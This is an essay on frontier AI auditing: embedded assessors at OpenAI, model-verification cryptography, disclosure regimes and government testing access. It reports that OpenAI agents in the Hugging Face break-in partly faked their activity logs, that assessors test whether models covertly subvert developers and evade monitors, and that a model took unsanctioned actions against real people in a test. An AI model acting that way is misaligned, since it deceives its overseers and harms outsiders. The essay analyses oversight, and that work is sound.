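An auditor can't see how a company monitors its own agents through an interface alone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that auditors need to work inside the developer to assess this monitoring, with access comparable to that of employees who assess the same risks. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The first embedded assessment in frontier AI was METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026.

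The second followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first allowed them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

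That last restriction was probably the most damaging. The investigators could read what the agents had written during the attack, but they couldn't change one instruction and rerun the main model to see whether it still attacked. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, which might have helped them check the activity logs that the agents had partly faked.

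The investigators were also short of time, with three people and six days to examine an incident involving about 1,200 agents. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More access wouldn't have solved this without more people or better tools, which supports Goyal and colleagues' point that regulators should consider access, data and computing power together.

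### The embedded assessments at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In October, METR described what this could mean for research on unreleased models that aims to understand the worst a developer's agents might plausibly do. METR proposed, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, that outside researchers should ideally get about the same access to code and infrastructure as employees working on such questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

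OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what the assessors may receive, depending on the task: model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with researchers. The list covers most kinds of access an auditor could want, but the individual agreements are much narrower. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the blogger thezvi quotes the other assessors' terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

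| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's attempts at tasks, and of monitoring records | One training run; a broader assessment of monitoring still awaits agreement on its scope |
| **Apollo Research** | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; test results; monitoring systems; researchers | OpenAI chooses which staff to make available and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
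| **Transluce** | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access |
| **Goodfire** | Study models' internal computations to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

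Apollo's assignment is the most ambitious. If its six people work full time, they will spend roughly 500 working days on it, nearly 30 times as many as the Hugging Face investigators had. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

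Each claim needs different evidence. Training data and reward records are relevant to the first, and Apollo can run its own tests for the second. To check the third, that no model has attempted subversion in internal use, Apollo will need logs covering much more than the behaviour OpenAI's monitors have already flagged, because an unnoticed attempt would disprove the claim. Checking the fourth requires the raw chains of thought and the monitors that read them.

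METR's terms let it set its own priorities and choose which searches and experiments to run, but only on one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed, which would have been a broad survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. METR can't tell from a single run, even the largest, whether something similar is happening elsewhere in the company.

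Goodfire has perhaps the deepest technical access, yet its work is the least like an audit. Although it will publish what it learns, its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models. This could well make the models safer, but it doesn't mean an outsider has checked whether OpenAI's claims are true.

Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't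 on the list.

This hardly matters for Goodfire's work, since the model's computations are the same whoever explains them, but it matters a great deal to an auditor trying to learn whether a manager ignored a warning. The employee who knows about the warning may not be on the list, and may not want to ask the company for permission to mention it. Unrestricted access to Slack would expose much that is unrelated to safety, so a search limited to agreed subjects might be a reasonable compromise.

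The choice of tasks leaves an even bigger gap. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the assessors see more than auditors usually do at AAL-1, but their work doesn't provide the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

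OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its plans with Transluce offer some evidence of this. The two intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how test results influence managers' release decisions, which would extend the auditor's work beyond the quality of the tests.

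Before Altman made his promise, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators in an ongoing arrangement. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for this purpose. An ongoing presence has a clear advantage over a six-week visit because auditors can see whether a company fixes the faults they find, and they already know its systems when an incident happens. For these reasons, Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments that cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment.

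They also propose a better default, under which the developer grants any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and tells the auditor that reason. At OpenAI, Transluce has to request access and the company decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

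## What can each instrument expose, and how can that be limited?

Developers resist deep audits mainly to protect trade secrets and privacy, as Goyal and colleagues note. Audits can also create security risks. An agency that has tested a model's hacking capabilities may hold working attacks on software that millions of people use, and it has to guard them at least as well as the developer would have.

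### What can leak

A leak of a model's weights would do the most lasting damage, because whoever copies them can run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards. Some other leaks do harm only for a limited time. A software flaw the model has found is dangerous until users install a fix, and news of a coming release is worth money to a trader only until the announcement.

| Information | Model submission | Documentation | Incident reporting | Audit access | Who could obtain it | Can the harm be undone? |
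|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | At risk if the tester holds a copy | Safe, though a document may describe how the developer guards them | Safe, though a report may show how a thief got in | At risk if the auditor holds a copy or can reach the servers | Foreign spies, criminals, a dishonest insider | No |
| **Training methods** | Slightly at risk, through the model's answers | At risk | Rarely at risk | At risk, through code, data and staff | Rivals, perhaps through an auditor's next employer | No, but the advantage fades |
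| **Dangerous capabilities** | At risk | At risk if the results are detailed | Sometimes at risk | At risk | Attackers, or the state that ran the tests | Partly, with better safeguards |
| **Unpatched software flaws** | At risk | At risk if the report gives examples | At risk, since an agent may have used one | At risk | Attackers and intelligence agencies | Only for systems that nobody has attacked yet |
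| **User data** | Slightly at risk, if the model has memorised some | Rarely at risk | At risk if the report includes logs or names victims | At risk, through logs and transcripts | Testers, officials, anyone who hacks them | No |
| **Market-sensitive news** | At risk, since a test reveals that a model exists | At risk, through development plans | At risk | At risk | Traders and rivals | No, but the news soon loses its value |

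Documentation is the safest of the four instruments for protecting weights, but it can expose a company's plans. Charnock and colleagues point out that rivals could learn about a new training run well before the release from details of how a company divides its computing power or how its internal models relate to its public ones. They suggest publishing only summaries of computing power use and keeping sensitive details to confidential reports. They also suggest that developers disclose the links between models to auditors and regulators first, and to the public after a short delay.

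Incident reports are short but can be unusually sensitive. If an agent broke out through an unknown flaw, a useful report has to describe the flaw, and a report due within 72 hours or five days may well arrive before a fix exists. Until then, an attacker who obtained the report could use it almost as a set of instructions.

### How real the risks are

People with only interface access to a model have worked out its properties, recovered some of its training data or copied its abilities, according to research cited by Goyal and colleagues. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200. The next year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20. Developers have since closed some of these routes, and one layer is a tiny part of a model, but both teams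 used access that anyone could buy.

Companies worry more about copying by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like an ordinary customer's. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how much the rivals' models gained. A government tester is easier to watch because the developer knows which account it uses. However, that account may have access to a version without safeguards, which makes it more attractive to steal.

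The closest case to a leak through an evaluator happened in April 2026. Members of a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it for selected partners, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. They used the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They also guessed the model's online location from details exposed in an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. To avoid notice, the group reportedly kept to harmless tasks such as building websites.

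The contractor was in much the same position as a safety evaluator, with a legitimate login to a restricted model and security that Anthropic didn't control. The damage was fairly limited because a company can cut off a login but can't recall stolen weights.

No regulator or safety evaluator is publicly known to have leaked a frontier developer's secrets, though few have held any for long. Government agencies in other fields have been hacked. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished results. The commission later charged a group that it said had made at least $4.1 million by trading on them. In January 2024, intruders got into a system holding chemical plants' security plans at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that now helps to set the benchmark for covered frontier models. CISA found no evidence that they had taken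 any data, but couldn't rule out that they had seen some.

Every extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, which is a guess, the chance of at least one is about 6% with three recipients and 18% with ten. This is a fair argument for sending the most sensitive material to very few recipients.

### What a state might do with the results

Test results can cause harm even without a leak, because the agency that receives them may want to use them. The NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models, protects government systems and also breaks into foreign ones. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system during a test, the agency could tell the software's maker, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

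States do keep such flaws. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows hacking tool that researchers attribute to the NSA. A month later, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix before the leak, but many users hadn't installed it. The US decides whether to reveal or keep a flaw through an inter-agency process, and individual decisions are mostly secret. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, so officials may well know about a flaw before anyone can fix it.

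Security agencies can reply that they need this knowledge for defence. In June 2026, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026), although it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla used the same model to find and patch more than 270 flaws in Firefox. Rival states will presumably have similar models soon, and a government that refused to learn what these models can do would be badly prepared.

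This is a strong argument for letting agencies see the results, but a much weaker one for letting them keep a flaw from the company that could fix it. A regime could satisfy both needs by requiring testers to report any new flaw to the software's maker unless someone outside the testing agency approves an exception. It could also leave the testing to a civilian body such as CAISI, although that body would still need the NSA's expertise to judge the most serious attacks. If developers suspect that their models are contributing to offensive operations, they may hand over less, at least while submission is voluntary.

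### Leaving the model where it is

The simplest protection for weights is hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and the tester sends it queries. The developer can log every query, limit how many the tester sends and end access when the test is over. The tester still learns what the model can do, since that is the purpose of the test.

Hosted access also moves some of the risk to the tester. The developer can read the tester's questions, which may be classified, and could train the next model to do well on them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) therefore look for safeguards that protect the evaluators as well as the developer's data. The tester must also trust the developer to say truthfully which model is answering.

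On-site work lets auditors see records and systems that the company would never send out. It protects secrets best when they are too large to memorise. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, so banning personal devices and outside connections does much to keep them on site. But a training method may fit in one sentence, which an auditor will remember after leaving.

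### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Its chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave has loaded. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google used an enclave in August to test a Gemini Flash Lite model with several partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The enclave hid the model's weights from the evaluators and their questions from Google.

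This solves the main problem of hosted access, that one side has to expose something to the other. Evaluators previously relied on contracts and on Google's promise not to log their questions. In the pilot, however, Google supplied both the model and the cloud service that kept the two sides apart, so an evaluator who distrusted Google would want a different host, or at least an independent inspection of the setup.

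*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists further weaknesses. Users of an enclave must trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the encryption keys. The chips offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. Current enclaves also aren't practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, so a successful test on a Flash Lite model doesn't mean the method would work on Google's best model. Speed is a smaller problem. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a measurement in which an enclave on an H100, a common AI chip, reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

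An auditor could in principle run white-box tests in an enclave too, by sending in a program that reads the model's internal computations and returns only a score. Someone would have to check that the program didn't leak the weights. Capping its output would help a lot, since extracting 800 gigabytes of weights at one megabyte a day would take about 2,200 years. As with on-site work, the cap would do little to protect secrets short enough to state in a sentence.

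The enclave's secrecy can also hide misuse. If the developer can't see the questions, it can't tell whether an intelligence officer is using the model to prepare an attack on a foreign network. The parties could agree on limits in advance, such as a system with no internet connection and a fixed number of queries, but these make misuse harder without ruling it out.

### Staff rules and legal duties

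Under all of these arrangements, some people still learn confidential information. Regulators and auditors can vet their staff, ban them from trading in AI companies' shares, and make them wait before joining a rival developer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving developers more access to the US government's vetting programmes, and evaluators could benefit from the same access. Vetting may catch spies, but it won't prevent careless leaks. Strict waiting periods also deter the experts auditors most need, since there are few of them and many will want to work for a developer later.

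Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect trade secrets. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. In the US, a federal employee who improperly reveals a company's trade secrets can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Private auditors usually sign a confidentiality agreement, which the developer can enforce in court.

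These duties deter officials and auditors with careers to lose. But they take effect mostly after a leak, when compensation can't retrieve a model's weights, and they don't bind foreign hackers. Deleting data early is probably the most useful duty, because deleted data can't be stolen from the agency. An overly broad confidentiality agreement can also keep an auditor from publishing an uncomfortable finding.

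### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer may want to prove that it deployed the model the government tested, without handing over the weights. A hash can help. It is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different result. Suppose that Tarn, the fictional developer, uses one for its model Larch:

1. On 1 March, Tarn calculates the hash of Larch's weights and publishes it. With SHA-256, a standard method, the result is 64 characters long however large the model is.
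2. In April, a government tester calculates the hash of the weights it is testing and records it in its report.
3. In September, an inspector calculates the hash of the weights on a server that answers Tarn's customers.

If all three hashes match, the weights are the same. This first step is a cryptographic commitment, because Tarn can't later find different weights that fit the published hash. Preparing two sets of weights with the same hash would take about 2^128 attempts, or some 10 trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

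The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but anyone with a stolen copy could use it to confirm that the copy was genuine. Tarn can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before it calculates the hash, and giving the number only to the tester and the inspector.

A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same. Tarn could still change Larch's safeguards, hidden instructions or tools, so Tarn should publish a hash for each of these as well. A mismatch shows that the weights file has changed, but not whether the change matters. It may be innocent, since developers often store the same model at lower precision to save money, which changes the hash.

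The inspector in September also learns about only one server. If 5% of Tarn's servers ran an altered model, an inspector who checked 20 at random would have a 36% chance of missing them all, and one who checked 60 would have a 5% chance. Tarn could also swap the weights back after the visit.

With hosted access, the tester can't carry out the second step because it never holds the file. It has to trust Tarn's statement that its questions went to the weights that match the hash. Trusted hardware can replace Tarn's statement. A chip hashes the weights as it loads them, then signs a statement linking the hash to the answers. Tarn would need such chips in both the test and the public service, and everyone would have to trust the chips' manufacturer. A receipt signed by Tarn wouldn't be enough because, as Song points out, the signature would come from the party under suspicion.

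A tester could instead recompute some of the answers, but it would need the weights. The remaining option is a mathematical proof.

### How far zero-knowledge proofs scale

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here, it shows that the committed weights produce a certain reply to a certain prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check this without seeing the weights.

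Anthropic published the largest demonstration, a research prototype called FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It generates proofs for replies from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds.

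Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. At that ratio, a service with 10,000 GPUs would need at least 720,000 more to prove every reply. But a regulator would need proofs for only a random sample. If a developer secretly used another model for 1% of replies, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those replies. FlashProve could prove 300 replies of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes on a single H100. The developer would have to record its replies before it learnt which ones the regulator had chosen.

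The cost is therefore already low enough for spot checks. The bigger obstacle is that the proof covers a slightly different model. Chips normally run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can change with the order of addition. A proof needs an exact answer, so FlashProve uses a whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies the researchers generated in the normal way matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position.

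Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that the two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times. A looser check would accept replies that differ in places, but might also accept some from another model. Without a looser check, the developer has to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

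Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits. FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens, and many conversations are much longer. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes might leak something about the weights. The commitment expires after about 16 million requests. The developer must then publish a new one, and somebody would have to confirm that it covers the weights the government tested.

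Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies with contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, from models with about 32 billion parameters. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model, and the computing costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. The whole-number versions of two of Sable's three models also scored up to 1.7 points lower than the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

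Other researchers reduce the work by checking only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces a full proof that takes 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model with a commitment that takes a few milliseconds. However, its proofs reveal some of the model's weights, which a closed developer wants to protect.

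Song's FlashProve-Next, a preprint by one independent researcher, tries to prove that a reply came from the model exactly as companies run it. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, would affect nearly all of the computation and so would fail the check.

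| System | Largest model | Cost | Are the weights hidden? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FlashProve** | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active | 72–94 times normal processing | Yes | Whole-number version; 1,024 tokens |
| **Sable** | About 32 billion | 41–50 times normal processing | No | Whole-number version |
| ***Seal, Then Sample*** | 70 billion | 21 minutes for 5 of 163 blocks | No | Simplified model; checks only a sample |
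| **FlashProve-Next** | 0.6 billion for a full reply at the intended strength | About 103 times normal processing | By design, but the mathematical proof is incomplete | Tolerates large errors by default |

Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests them on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving the operations it covers takes about two minutes for 512 tokens of text. A frontier model trains on trillions of tokens, so a regulator couldn't rely on this method to confirm how much computation a company had used or which data it had left out.

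A proof about one model also can't show that the company isn't running another. A developer could supply a proof for every public reply and still use an undeclared model for its own research. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes early work on sensors that record a data centre's power use. The sensors could help inspectors tell what kind of work the chips were doing without seeing any weights, but the readings are coarse and wouldn't identify the model.

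## Who should see what is disclosed?

Enclaves and proofs can limit what recipients learn, but somebody still has to choose the recipients. Suppose testers find that Larch, a model made by the fictional company Tarn, can break into a common type of hospital server. If Tarn publishes the finding, hospitals can protect themselves, but criminals also learn that the servers are vulnerable. If Tarn tells only a security agency, hospitals depend on the agency to warn them.

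### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | What it can do with the information | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **The public** | Compare companies, spot false claims, change supplier, put pressure on lawmakers | Attackers and rivals read it too |
| **Civilian regulator** | Ask questions, require changes where the law allows, write better rules, publish findings | May lack money, experts or legal powers |
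| **Security agencies** | Judge the worst attacks with classified knowledge, protect government systems | Publish little, and may want to use a flaw themselves |
| **Foreign governments** | Protect their own systems, enforce their own laws, repeat another government's tests | May use the same knowledge for spying |
| **Other developers** | Look for the same flaw in their own models, copy a safeguard | May exploit commercial details |
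| **Auditors** | Compare the developer's claims with its records | Often depend on the developer for access and future work |

Publication can't be reversed, but it allows input from people no official would have thought to ask. If only a regulator sees a finding, the regulator may fail to act, and outsiders can't tell. Most regimes therefore need more than one kind of recipient, not all of whom need the same detail.

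### Differential disclosure

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes "differential disclosure", in which the type of information determines who receives it. Details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data and computing power, would go only to governments. Safety test results and descriptions of incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and security measures would also go to other developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

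Under this scheme, Tarn would tell other developers that Larch had used a password it found, so they could check whether their own agents did the same. Only the government would learn how Tarn had trained Larch.

The scheme protects trade secrets well, but it is weaker at limiting who sees dangerous information. In the worked examples, a list of the data centres used for training goes only to governments, while evidence that a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen also goes to rival developers and outside experts. Rivals have a reason to be told, since their models may have the same ability, but they need to know only that Larch gives this kind of help and which safeguard stops it. They don't need to see its answers. A better scheme would sort information by danger as well as by commercial value.

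Kolt and colleagues also concede that their categories overlap. A new method of making models follow instructions is a safeguard that other developers could use, but it may also give the company that developed it an advantage over them, and Kolt and colleagues leave open who should see it.

Developers could protect their reputations by reporting some incidents to each other anonymously, but there are so few developers that a description of the tests might identify the company.

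The public doesn't receive disclosures directly under the scheme, although the outside experts represent it to some extent. Not every government qualifies as a recipient either. An agency should be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads and act on it, and be independent enough to do so impartially. Developers could also send different material to different agencies, for example information on biological risks to biosecurity specialists.

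### The unpublished American framework

The US framework for voluntary reviews of models before release divides recipients much more crudely. Hardly anyone besides officials and participating companies knows the rules.

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was finished. The next day, officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three sources who said only companies in the process would get the details. Officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor.

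Outsiders know about the contents of Washington's AI framework only from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a framework for closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should reportedly submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from different agencies will review it.

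One reported rule would limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean that the company's own staff couldn't freely use the model. If so, the framework contains one of the few limits anywhere on internal deployment, but outsiders can't be sure without seeing its text.

Smaller developers and those that release their weights complain that officials left them out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their developers some trouble and could help them catch up. But some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules. Secrecy may also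 defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme, because a company that hasn't seen the terms has little reason to sign up.

In September, more than two dozen organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) lists signatories as far apart as Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group. The signatories argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government and entrench the most powerful developers, and that Congress should be involved. Since these groups would disagree about how strict the rules should be, their joint request suggests that strictness isn't their main objection.

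### The case for secrecy

The White House hasn't publicly explained why it is withholding the framework, so others have to supply the reasons. The strongest reason involves the classified cyber benchmark. If its questions were public, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which attacks American officials fear most. Companies may also speak more freely if they know that rivals won't read the terms they accepted. And officials who are still working out the rules can change them more easily in private.

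These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but most of the framework could be public without revealing them. The White House could publish who decides whether a model is covered, how long the decision takes, what the company must hand over, who else gets early access and how a company can object. China publishes the pass marks that providers must meet in its chatbot tests.

Flexibility helps officials, but critics fear it. Shortly before Trump signed the June order, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Engadget that an opaque process would let any administration use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons (Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*). There is no public evidence that this has happened. If it did, the company would struggle to show that officials had departed from rules that only they may read.

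The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text in August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies to enforce the request, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still unpublished around 10 September, when CBS News found no sign of a release date. The administration doesn't appear to have released it since.

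### CAISI stops publishing

The public has also lost most of what it used to learn from CAISI. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources for this. The White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models and share results inside the government.

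The pause was supposed to be temporary, but CAISI was still not publishing in November, three months after the White House finished the framework. By then the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

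Critics of this arrangement worry that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's. But money wouldn't restore its independence, which is one of the qualities Kolt and colleagues look for in a recipient. CAISI has also had no permanent director since the summer.

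When officials stay silent, companies can choose what the public hears. For example, the public knows of CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's new safeguards only from Anthropic. Anthropic's account may well be fair, but a company with a bad result would have no reason to announce it, so outsiders will tend to hear about good results.

The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. Unlike a crash rating, though, a detailed account of a model's attacks might help an attacker. CAISI could still publish a short assessment that left out the attacks, as it did before June. Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed giving the job to a civilian agency, wants oversight to be somewhere "it can be seen and questioned".

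### What UK AISI was allowed to see

UK AISI still publishes test results, including unflattering ones about American models. For example, in the exercise in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 against real people and organisations. With CAISI silent, the public depends more on UK AISI, which lost access to some of the models in September.

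Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

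Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had received the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

| Model | What is known about UK AISI's access |
|---|---|
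| **GPT-6 Astra** | Tested before release, according to de Zoete |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | Not received before release, according to de Zoete |
| **Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna** | Launched on 22 September; the White House reportedly asked the companies to withhold new models until US testing |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | Under evaluation in October, according to the British government |

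A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official's claim is compatible with UK AISI's early test of Astra, provided the Americans had finished their test first.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* summarises the stated aim as securing American systems before foreign partners could use the models. This makes some sense, because if a model can find flaws in US government networks, anyone with access to it may find them too, including an ally's testers. But the delay could easily use up all the time before release. If American reviewers took the full 30 days and the company launched the next day, UK AISI would have no time to test the model first. That matters because a second team catches mistakes that the first one missed, and because British hospitals run much of the same software as American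 ones.

The White House reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but admitted that a country that relies on other people's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). UK AISI has no legal right to the models, so it could lose access again just as quickly. The EU faces less of this risk because its AI Office can legally demand access when it has grounds to.

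### What evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators can give the public some of the information that officials don't release, but only if they are allowed to publish their findings. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

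Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, in private, both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

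Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms until the two sides had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

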